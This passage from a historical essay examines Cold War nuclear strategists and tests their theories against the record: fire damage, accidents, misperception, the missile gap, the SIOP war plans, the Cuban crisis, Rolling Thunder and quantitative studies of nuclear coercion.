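The historian of science Benjamin Wilson thinks this shared language did harm. His book *Strange Stability* (2025) is about the natural and social scientists who advised the government and founded the field of arms control, which aimed to make the arms race safer without ending it. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson said the usual picture of them as independent thinkers who restrained the military is wrong, or at least incomplete.

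Wilson argues that the idea of strategic stability came after the policies it supposedly produced. Americans were talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and they later applied the theory flexibly, often to justify what they already wanted. He also argues that the advisers had close ties to military institutions and weapons contractors, and that they always recommended more research and development, whatever else they proposed. They put great effort into arguing against the alternative, disarmament, on the grounds that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would have a dangerous advantage. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the organisations they represented.

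The order of events at RAND supports the first part. The team that recommended moving the bombers in 1954 was answering a practical question from the Air Force, and the language of stability came later. Wohlstetter himself wrote in 1985 that the theory of second-strike deterrence grew out of the base study. People often solve a problem before they can state the principle behind the solution, so this sequence doesn't count heavily against the theory. Loosbrock's treatment of Wohlstetter's essay is a clearer case of what Wilson describes, because Loosbrock used the idea of a surviving force to argue for protecting the Air Force's budget.

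The claim about disarmament is harder to defend as an account of motives. Frederick Dunn made the same argument about cheating in his introduction to Brodie's 1946 book, before there was a missile industry and when RAND was a few months old. He may have been wrong, but he had no contractor to please. Showing who paid the person making an argument also doesn't settle whether it is correct, because a convenient argument can still be true.

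The best tests are cases where the advisers' arguments conflicted with the contractors' interests, as they did over Safeguard. Bethe and Wiesner, who had spent years advising the government, fought this multibillion-dollar system that the Pentagon and its suppliers wanted. Wohlstetter could have cited the base study, which concluded that the Air Force could do its job with fewer bombers.

The test ban supports Wilson's argument more strongly. Scientists who backed the 1963 treaty could fairly call it an achievement, since it ended American and Soviet atmospheric tests. But the laboratories kept testing underground, and the United States conducted most of its more than one thousand nuclear tests after signing the treaty.

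## What the strategists' methods left out

By 1969 even the opponents of a weapon were arguing about how many missiles would survive a first strike. Such calculations left out some of the things that matter most in a nuclear war. Planners could have filled some of these gaps with better data, for example on how far a bomb would spread fire, but not the gaps that came from treating war as a choice governments make by comparing payoffs.

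### Fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings with a wave of compressed air, called blast, and with heat that starts fires. If enough fires start at once, they can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air pulls in winds of hurricane strength. A firestorm burned about 4.5 square miles of Hiroshima. Yet for more than half a century afterwards, American war planners counted only the damage from blast. *Whole World on Fire*, a 2004 book by the Stanford historian Lynn Eden, tries to explain why.

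*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises Eden's main example, a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Within tens of minutes, a single fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly three and a half to four and a half miles. Blast would wreck a much smaller area. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that fire doubles the damage from modern weapons.

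Fire matters more as bombs get bigger. The reach of blast grows only with the cube root of the bomb's energy, as Brodie assumed in his 1946 guess about bomb size. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so its reach grows with the square root, apart from what the air absorbs. A one-megaton bomb has 80 times the energy of a 12.5-kiloton one, roughly the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast covers about 19 times the area and its heat up to 80 times. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, calculated that a one-megaton airburst could start fires across about 175 square miles, though he called the outer edge highly speculative. He estimated that attacks in or near cities would kill two to four times as many people as predicted by the standard method, which relied on blast. Even a small attack aimed at industry might kill two to three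 times as many people as the government expected from an attack aimed at the population.

Leaving out fire also made planners ask for too many weapons. If a bomb destroys 40 square miles but planners count only 20, they will assign four bombs to a city of 80 square miles when two would be enough.

Eden traces the omission of fire damage to organisational routine. In the Second World War, Air Force analysts wanted to know which buildings a bomb would knock down, and they kept asking that question afterwards. The physicist Harold Brode, who studied blast for decades before turning to fire, recalled in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that the surveyors at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed because fire had spoiled their evidence about blast. The planners hired civil engineers who understood buildings but no comparable experts on fire. By the early 1950s they had a numbering system that predicted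 blast damage to each type of target quite accurately.

The tests reinforced the planners' habit of leaving out fire. In March 1953 the government built wooden houses near a nuclear explosion in Nevada and took care that they would not burn. Postol describes houses of this kind as having white paint, metal blinds, pale asbestos shingles, and no gas or electricity. Each test gave the planners better figures for blast but none for fire, so fire continued to seem too unpredictable to include.

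Some reviewers suggested other explanations. One thought planners might have found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) answered that she had considered both ideas and found no special sensitivity about fire among the people who did the calculations.

Several people, including some at RAND, had noticed that damage estimates left out fire. In their 1952 report on the hydrogen bomb, Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. According to Burr, RAND's later work nevertheless tended to reinforce the habit of counting only blast damage. Blast was a sensible measure for the bombers in underground shelters that Wohlstetter and Hoffman studied, but a poor one for cities.

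In 1960 the military drew up its first combined nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the plan's standard for destroying a target was so high that the ruined buildings of Hiroshima would not have met it. He was also certain there would be many firestorms. Eisenhower's science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, told the president that the planners had neglected fire and fallout, and Eisenhower said the briefing "frightened the devil out of me". The planning staff replied in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur".

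Defenders of the planners have a reasonable case. Zimmerman (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review with the same title as the book, pointed out that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He also accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy, though she had argued against that explanation, and he later apologised for misstating the bombs in her examples. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, add that the planners had a motive to count fire, because it would have made each weapon look more effective. The Pentagon paid for years of work on predicting it and judged all the results failures. Brode disagreed, because he thought fire was about as predictable as blast. But in the early 1990s the vice admiral who helped run the planning staff said that "fire is gravy" and stopped the research.

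The science of fire damage is still unsettled. Eden acknowledges that she sided with Postol and Brode in a dispute that was still going on. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that existing models poorly predict how fires would start and spread in a bombed city.

A planner who must be sure of destroying a particular factory can reasonably ignore a fire that might not start, but someone estimating how many people would die, or how many weapons are enough, cannot ignore it. If a firestorm has an even chance of happening and would double the deaths, the expected death toll is 50 per cent higher than an estimate that leaves fire out. Frankel and colleagues accept that a broad estimate of this kind is possible.

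Fire was a known effect, but military scientists did not expect the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion to reach as far as it did. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out some street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Telstar, an early communications satellite, failed within months because of electrons the bomb had left in orbit. In 1983 five scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could cool the Earth enough to stop farming. Critics disputed how much smoke there would be and how long it would stay up, and the argument has continued. Frankel and colleagues think that planners have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that no agency has ever paid for serious work on the social and psychological ones.

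Kahn could not have included effects that nobody had discovered, but he acknowledged a gap in his analysis of those he studied. "We did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study," he wrote of his civil defence work. Green called this passage the most graphic admission of inadequacy in the history of intellectual controversy. A survivor weakened by radiation, for example, is less able to do the farm work that the recovery Kahn predicted depended on.

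### Accidents and the chain of command

A nuclear force contains thousands of people following procedures that sometimes fail, but in his calculations Ellsberg treated a government as one person who learns the facts, compares the losses and acts.

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, because a test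 tape simulating an attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan used these cases to compare two theories about dangerous technology. According to one, good organisations can make it very safe through backups, training and learning from mistakes. According to the other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to react. Sagan had expected the optimistic theory to do well, since nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, but he thought the pessimistic one explained the record better. In Wisconsin, for example, the danger came from an alarm meant to protect the bombers and missiles.

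Bruce Blair, a scholar and former Minuteman launch officer, studied whether anyone could give the order to retaliate. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) he argued that the usual comparisons of surviving weapons overlooked the headquarters and radio links needed to launch them. If an attack could destroy these, commanders had a strong reason to fire on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed. They would then have minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

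A president can reduce that danger by letting commanders act without him. Brodie had recommended something like this in 1946, and in the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Advance authorisation makes retaliation more certain, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake.

The strategists had seen much of this themselves, and it is wrong to say that they ignored accidents. Getting the order through was one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. Schelling put false alarms at the centre of his model of surprise attack and wrote about accidents for the general public. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, led a 1958 study of accidental and unauthorised explosions that recommended locks on the weapons. His co-authors included a psychiatrist. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons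 in Europe.

The strategists' models were less good at showing where accidents come from. Schelling treated the chance of a false alarm as something a government sets through its choice of radar, but nobody in Washington had chosen the faulty wiring that caused a false alarm at a Wisconsin airfield in 1962.

No accident ever led to war, as a defender can point out. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk was. If the chance of an accidental war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would still have been about 64 per cent. More data on near-accidents would help narrow the range of plausible estimates, although armed forces usually keep such data secret.

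### Misperception

Green wrote in 1964 that deterrence theory rests on the "heroic assumption" that most decision-makers in every nuclear power act rationally, most of the time, towards the particular ends of deterrence, and see their situation much as the analyst does. He doubted this assumption because he thought Cold War pressures distorted the information that reached governments.

Political scientists who drew on psychology later gathered evidence on this point. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information into what they already believe. They tend to see an opponent's behaviour as more centrally planned than it is, and to assume that the opponent recognises their peaceful intentions. An accident like the one in Wisconsin could therefore look to Moscow like a deliberate move.

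Richard Ned Lebow studied 26 international crises for *Between Peace and War* (1981). He found that governments often provoked a crisis because of trouble at home or fear of losing ground abroad, and then persuaded themselves that the other side would back down. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders discounted Chinese warnings against advancing into North Korea, and China entered the war. If Lebow is right, making a threat clearer or stronger may do little to deter a leader who needs to believe it is a bluff.

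Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor (1962) showed how American officials missed warnings of the attack among a mass of irrelevant signals. In their studies of bases and missiles, the strategists used her work to show that surprise was possible, but they still assumed that the leaders on each side would judge the odds correctly.

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made the best reply to Lebow in a 1989 article. They argued that when a threat works, the other side does nothing and there is no crisis to study, so a collection of crises consists largely of cases where deterrence failed. Lebow's cases can show how leaders go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

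Protected forces also leave more room for error, because leaders must think an enemy attack more likely before they would strike first. In the example used for Schelling's model, that threshold rises from 40 to 90 per cent. If the true chance of attack is 10 per cent but frightened leaders believe it is 50, they will strike if their missiles are exposed and wait if the missiles are protected. Wohlstetter's advice was therefore useful even if leaders misjudge the chance badly, as long as they can still compare the losses from striking and waiting. A leader under extreme stress may be unable to make that comparison.

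### Values that do not fit in a payoff

By Green's count, Kahn's figures for a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million dead. Green concluded that Kahn had no principle for choosing his data, so another analyst could not repeat the work. That is too harsh, because Kahn's table was meant to show that attacks of different sizes kill different numbers of people. But Green was right that readers could not tell why Kahn used different figures in different places.

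Green's objection to the word "rational" is deeper, and research on weapons effects cannot answer it. A strategy is rational only in relation to what somebody wants. Calling deterrence the rational policy for the United States implies that the analyst knows what Americans value and how they would rank survival, freedom and the lives of foreigners. Green thought no strategist knew this. He believed the important choices, including whether to disarm, were political, and that any competent intellectual could follow everything about them except the secret facts. He argued that the strategists made their opponents look biased or ignorant by presenting these choices as technical. He developed the argument in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966).

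The strategists did have arguments against disarmament, such as Dunn's point in 1946 that it would reward a country that hid a few bombs. A reader could judge that argument without training, which rather supports Green. Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, reaches a similar conclusion from RAND's work on bombers, bases and cities. He argues that this work stayed influential more because it was useful for telling "scientific" and "rational" stories than because it fit reality. This may be truer of the work on cities than of the base study, which gave the Air Force a practical reason to move its bombers.

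The mathematician Anatol Rapoport, whom Green cited on the limits of game theory, went further in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He knew the mathematics better than most of the strategists, and he argued that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, so the odds in their calculations were their own opinions. He also thought people had drawn almost the opposite of the right lesson from game theory. In his view, the prisoner's dilemma shows how much both players gain from trust, so the useful question is how enemies might come to trust each other.

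Rapoport's main subject was the difference between asking what an action will gain and asking whether it is permissible at all. An analyst can include enemy lives in a payoff table by counting each Soviet death as one-tenth as bad as an American one, or as equally bad. But any such number implies that a large enough gain would justify killing a whole city. Someone who believes that deliberately burning children is never permissible has no number to put in the table, and leaving that belief out changes the question from whether the act is permissible to what it would gain.

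The usual defence of deterrence is that it threatens killing in order to prevent it. A government that gave up the threat might make war more likely, and its clean conscience would not help the people killed if war came. This is a serious moral argument, but the strategists' calculations assume it and cannot support it, because a threat is believable only if people are prepared to carry it out.

### The language

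In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher, was one of ten women among forty-eight people at a workshop on nuclear strategy. She stayed on for a year at the university centre that ran it, listening to lectures and interviewing students. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) described the language she heard there as "technostrategic", built from the same habits of thought as systems analysis and game theory.

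Much of the language was euphemism. A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Dead civilians were called "collateral damage", and a strike on missile sites was called "surgically clean", although official estimates of the deaths from such an attack ran from 2 million to 50 million. The lecturers also used a great deal of sexual imagery, apparently without noticing. Cohn warned against inferring their motives from it. She liked many of the men and found them unusually humorous, intelligent and decent, which made her wonder all the more how they could talk as they did.

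Cohn then learned the language, and her own thinking changed. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) describes the later part of her article, in which she enjoyed the acronyms and found that people now listened to her. She was frightened to realise that nuclear war had come to seem distant and abstract. She also noticed that the discussions were much more about whether weapons would survive than whether people would. RAND's own terms fit this description, since "vulnerability" in R-266 meant the danger to bombers.

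Eden describes a briefing on the American war plan at which an officer was presenting percentages of targets destroyed. Someone in the audience asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides.

Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, partly defends the language. She argues that every field has jargon, that most people in hers want to avoid nuclear war, and that the work may be impossible without some emotional distance. She admits she gets impatient with newcomers who recoil from the vocabulary, but thinks their reaction is probably the normal one.

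Cohn's evidence comes from the year she spent at one centre, two decades after the strategists' rise. It shows how the language affected her, but not whether it made any official more willing to use nuclear weapons, which Larkin lists as an open question. Players in the political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also seldom talked about morality, yet they hardly ever used nuclear weapons, so abstract language evidently doesn't stop people from being cautious.

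### Who was not in the game

The strategists' game models usually had two players, the American and Soviet leaders. Everyone else could be harmed in these models but had no decisions to make.

Nuclear weapons also harmed people without a war. In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test dropped fallout on the people of Rongelap in the Marshall Islands, and American forces took about two days to evacuate them. Brodie learned from this test how far fallout could spread. In 1956 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the tests were important from "a humanitarian aspect" because they were leading to bombs with proportionately less fallout. The strategists did not run the tests, and physicists designed the bombs, so both groups share responsibility for leaving out this harm. Doctors could partly fill the gap by examining the islanders and counting the cancers.

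West Germans were in a different position, because the strategists were planning to defend them. In a 1955 NATO exercise called Carte Blanche, aircraft simulated dropping 335 nuclear weapons, mostly on German soil, and the German press reported an estimate of 1.7 million Germans dead. Ten years later Brodie proposed using nuclear weapons early in a European war to reassure the allies. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked how much encouragement the allies would find in a strategy that, if used, would devastate most of Europe. Schelling's trip-wire argument similarly depends on American soldiers dying and requires no estimate of how many Germans would die around them.

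Allied governments spoke for their own people, and many of them asked for American nuclear protection. That does not justify giving "the West" a single payoff in a model, because a single payoff cannot represent a government that wants the nuclear threat but dreads its use.

People in the target countries had even less say. The 1960 plan targeted China and the Soviet Union's allies as well as the Soviet Union, and General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese when it might not even be their war. The next year Ellsberg, then still at RAND, drafted a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff about how many people their plan would kill. According to his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the Chiefs expected up to 325 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China. When asked about other countries, they raised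 the total to about 600 million, including roughly 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. Ellsberg noted that these figures did not include deaths from fire.

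## How the strategists' claims compare with the historical record

In 1961 most of the evidence needed to judge the strategists' work was secret, as was the Joint Chiefs' estimate of 600 million deaths. Governments have since opened many of their files, former Soviet officials have given interviews, and political scientists have compiled lists of crises and threats. These sources make it possible to check some of the strategists' beliefs about vulnerability, bargaining, and their own influence.

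### The missile gap

In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962, according to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*. By 1960 the agencies disagreed about the number, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their rival forecasts. In the summer of 1961 new intelligence, much of it from the first spy satellites, led to the far lower figures in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

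| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The last forecast was good. In a 1963 estimate published by the State Department, the agencies put the number of launchers ready that October at 105 to 120. They had also learned that the Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first type of intercontinental missile, so even the estimate of 10 to 25 for 1961 was probably too high.

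The forecasters of 1960 admitted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had no direct evidence of the rate of production and had not positively identified a single launch site outside the test ranges. They tried instead to work out what Soviet leaders would want. One method was to calculate how many missiles it would take to cripple SAC's bomber bases in a first salvo, much as Wohlstetter and Hoffman had done in 1954. The answers changed so much with the assumptions that the agencies decided they could not base a forecast on them. The Army's intelligence chief correctly thought that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence and that his colleagues were wrong to set it aside. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, had the highest forecast. Its intelligence chief still dissented in September 1961, when he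 put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers.

Wohlstetter's main argument was conditional, so this does not refute it. He and Hoffman had calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 per cent of SAC's bombers if the bombers stood unprotected on their bases. The CIA forecast the same number of missiles for mid-1961. The Soviets did not have them then, but that did not change what 150 missiles could do. They had nearly that many by late 1963, when the United States had missiles in silos and submarines.

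Wohlstetter is more open to criticism over how urgent he thought the danger was. A planner who prepares for whatever the enemy could build will often prepare for forces that never appear. That is reasonable when protection is cheap, as it was in RAND's 1956 proposals, but it is a much weaker justification for buying hundreds of extra missiles. The politicians who complained of a missile gap were counting weapons before an attack, which Wohlstetter had told them not to do. But he also commented on Kennedy's speeches during the campaign, and his essay had helped convince readers that the danger was close.

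In 1961 the vulnerable force was the Soviet one. Its few launchers were unprotected, and it needed hours to fire a second salvo. That September, during the dispute over Berlin, the economist and White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed an alternative to the American war plan. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) describes a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Kennedy never ordered it, but Soviet generals had reason to worry. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that former Soviet officers and defence officials recalled constantly fearing an American first strike in a crisis, and thinking for years that they needed the option of striking first themselves. American plans included the same option. Schelling had used invented numbers to work out the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but it did describe something real.

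### The first war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962 (SIOP-62) is a good test of the strategists' influence because the military wrote it in 1960, when RAND's ideas were already well known. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on it in September 1961. The text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

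The planners narrowed more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations and found that weapons on 1,060 aiming points would cover them all. American forces would launch 3,267 nuclear weapons if they had at least 14 hours to prepare, while the part of the force on alert would launch 1,685 if there was almost no warning. The plan's fourteen "options" differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. A president could leave out most targets in Eastern Europe, and could in principle order that no weapon be aimed at a city, but the briefer warned that this would carry "grave risks" because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

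The mixture of targets came from a study by a military staff under Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, which had compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and a combination of the two. Hickey's staff preferred the combination, and Eisenhower approved it in February 1960. None of this resembles Kahn's ladder or the idea of holding cities hostage. The planners also did not include a specific figure for how many bases would survive a Soviet attack, which Wohlstetter's team had spent two years calculating. They expected to lose bases, so they assigned weapons from several places to the same target.

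Eisenhower had asked for at least a 75 per cent chance of delivering a weapon to each target. According to Burr, the planners averaged 85 per cent. That increase can require 50 per cent more bombers. If each bomber has an even chance of getting through, two give a 75 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and reaching 85 per cent takes a third bomber. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the example of a Russian city the size of Nagasaki. The plan assigned it three 80-kiloton weapons, although a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki.

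RAND strategists had more effect on the next version, SIOP-63. In May 1961 the Pentagon sent the commanders a memorandum, drafted by Ellsberg, that called for options short of an all-out attack and for a reserve force to threaten cities later in a war. The staff who wrote SIOP-63 were told to provide five attack options. The first two would spare cities as far as possible, and the last would target them. The plan took effect in August 1962 and shaped American war planning until the mid-1970s.

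The new plan was still enormously destructive. Commanders needed a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to each nuclear site, and an attack on cities had to do significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the hundred largest cities of the Soviet Union and China. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. The planners also doubted the reasoning behind the new options. The staff's historians wrote that nobody could know whether the Soviets would accept the American argument for sparing cities. A nuclear attack would also probably wreck the communications that a president needed to choose among options. Wohlstetter had made the same point in 1958.

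McNamara later adopted a standard he called "assured destruction", which meant killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population in a second strike. He used it to help decide how many weapons to buy, but the targets in the war plan did not change to match it. Burr (2023) gives an estimate that a full American attack would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, and that the alert force alone would kill about 80 million, or 37 per cent. By McNamara's standard, the alert force was already more than enough if it survived to be launched.

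### Justification or influence

The historian Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists' ideas mostly served to justify what officials had already decided to do. The journalist Fred Kaplan credited the ideas with much more influence in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). In his account, William Kaufmann briefed McNamara on sparing cities within weeks of McNamara taking office, and McNamara took up the idea almost at once. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991), also treated strategic ideas as shaping policy, and thought them worth studying for that reason.

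SIOP-62 supports Kuklick's argument, since officers wrote it without much help from RAND and defended it against critics. Assured destruction also supports his argument, since McNamara wanted to limit the number of missiles and Enthoven's table gave him a reason that sounded scientific.

SIOP-63, the American nuclear war plan, is difficult to explain as only a response to complaints about excessive destruction. The Army, the Navy and Eisenhower's science adviser had all made such complaints, so McNamara would probably have asked for changes even if RAND had never existed. But he could have answered them by demanding fewer and smaller weapons. Instead he asked for a plan that would let a president spare cities and keep a reserve to bargain with. That scheme came from RAND consultants and Pentagon officials, and the Joint Chiefs wrote much of it into their orders.

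Kaplan therefore seems right about what McNamara asked for, and Kuklick closer to the truth about the plan American crews would have carried out. The base study of the 1950s partly supports both accounts, because the Air Force was already moving toward the bomber basing RAND recommended.

### Cuba

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy secretly taped his advisers' discussions, and Soviet records and witnesses became available around the end of the Cold War, so historians know more about this crisis than about any other between nuclear powers.

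The Cuban missile crisis began with a failed commitment. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, but Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send them, and they were already on their way. Schelling had written that a commitment works only if the other side sees it in time. The warning came too late to deter Khrushchev, but Kennedy was still bound by it. On the first day of the crisis he told his advisers that he should have said he did not care.

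Schelling's idea that a crisis is a competition in taking risks holds up in part. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba raised the danger of a clash at sea and left Khrushchev to decide whether to continue, though it did not itself remove any missiles. Both leaders wrote and spoke of their fear of losing control of events, and this fear helped produce a settlement.

But once the danger was plain, Kennedy and Khrushchev spent most of their effort reducing it. Kennedy rejected the air strike that the Joint Chiefs wanted and gave Soviet ships extra time before the navy stopped any. On 27 October a Soviet battery shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot. Officers on the island had fired without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be gone within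 a few months, as long as Moscow kept the arrangement secret.

The leaders also did not know how much risk they were taking. Kennedy's advisers discussed an invasion without knowing that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, or that they numbered some 40,000 troops, several times the American estimate. The advisers could not have judged from what they saw during the two-week crisis whether an invasion carried a small or a large chance of nuclear war.

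The secrecy about Turkey misled the strategists too. In 1965, when Brodie cited Moscow's withdrawal as evidence that nuclear threats work, he did not know that Khrushchev had received something in return. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, more fairly count the crisis as a partial success for both countries.

Scholars still disagree about whether American nuclear superiority mattered. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, write that Kennedy came out of the Cuban missile crisis thinking superiority was useless. Trachtenberg found no sign in the transcripts that American officials had counted weapons and become bolder because of their lead, but he thought Soviet leaders had been very conscious of their inferiority. Both findings can be true, because a lead may worry the weaker side without emboldening the stronger one.

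### Bombing North Vietnam

From March 1965 to the autumn of 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, partly to persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South. The bombing began in a limited area and became heavier by stages, with pauses in which Hanoi could respond. The officials who designed it wanted each step to suggest that worse would follow, but Hanoi sent more troops south.

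Some scientists noticed the failure early. In the summer of 1966 a group that included Kistiakowsky and Wiesner, who had advised Eisenhower and Kennedy, arranged a study of the bombing for McNamara. The participants concluded that the campaign had not measurably affected Hanoi's ability to fight in the South. Natural scientists were again advising a defence secretary on strategy, now using data from a real campaign.

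Ellsberg's critical risk, the loss from giving in divided by the loss from punishment, shows why bombing failed to make Hanoi give in. Suppose Hanoi's leaders counted giving up the South as a loss of 90 and the bombing as a loss of 60. The ratio is then 150 per cent, so they would refuse even if they were certain to be bombed. The formula easily fits the failure, but only with numbers chosen afterwards. In 1965 nobody in Washington knew how much Hanoi's leaders would endure, and officials who thought in terms of signals tended to assume that enough bombing would make them give in.

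Schelling bears real but limited responsibility for the bombing of North Vietnam. He had popularised the idea of using military force as a form of bargaining, and in *Arms and Influence* he praised the American air strikes of August 1964 as a well-judged reprisal. John McNaughton, who was one of McNamara's closest aides and helped plan the bombing, was a friend of Schelling's and knew his work well. According to Kaplan, McNaughton asked Schelling in 1964 what Washington should demand that Hanoi stop doing. Americans had to be able to see that Hanoi had stopped, and Hanoi had to be unable to simply resume when the bombing ended. The two men talked for over an hour and thought of nothing suitable. Schelling did advise that if the bombing had not worked within about three weeks, it never would.

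Schelling's theory contained good reasons to doubt Rolling Thunder. He had written that compelling an enemy is harder than deterring one and that a threat meant to compel needs a deadline, which Rolling Thunder lacked. Washington was also demanding that Hanoi abandon the aim it cared about most. But these warnings concerned particular threats, and a reader could more easily take from his books the general lesson that carefully measured violence sends messages an enemy will understand. Johnson and McNamara decided to bomb and continued for more than three years, long past the three weeks Schelling had allowed.

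### Counting threats

Any single crisis may have had unusual causes, so some political scientists look for patterns across many. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used a list of 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Because some threats came from several states at once, the list yields 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

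| Challenger | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

Nuclear powers did slightly worse than other states at winning concessions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflicts. The result was the same when they took the number of warheads into account or counted partial concessions as successes. Nuclear states were also hardly more likely to make a show of force, doing so in 78 per cent of cases against 74 per cent for other states. If Schelling's theory described how governments usually behave, nuclear powers should have taken more risks and gained more by taking them.

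Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing disputed territory, and that using them in most disputes would harm the attacker far more than winning would benefit it. Governments could make nuclear threats more believable by giving up some control, as Schelling proposed, but leaders dislike doing that.

Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 20 crises between nuclear powers, divided into 52 observations, and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He reasoned that a state with a larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a greater risk of one. In the invented example used for Schelling's threats, the Americans could accept a risk of up to 6 per cent. If superiority cut their loss in an all-out war from 500 to 300, they could accept up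 to 10 per cent.

In an exchange on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre because weaker states seemed to coerce better than strong ones, which he took as a sign that their list was faulty. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, answered that scholars should judge a dataset by how it was compiled, not by whether they like the results. They also criticized his data, in which he had entered each confrontation twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat. He had counted the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they thought the superior American side lost, as four observations in favour of superiority, because the Soviet Union had more warheads than Britain or France. When they allowed for alliances, the advantage of superiority disappeared. They conceded that his main result survived, in a weaker form, after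 a separate error in the data was corrected.

David Logan later reworked both sets of data and, according to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, found little sign that the nuclear balance affected the outcome of crises or threats.

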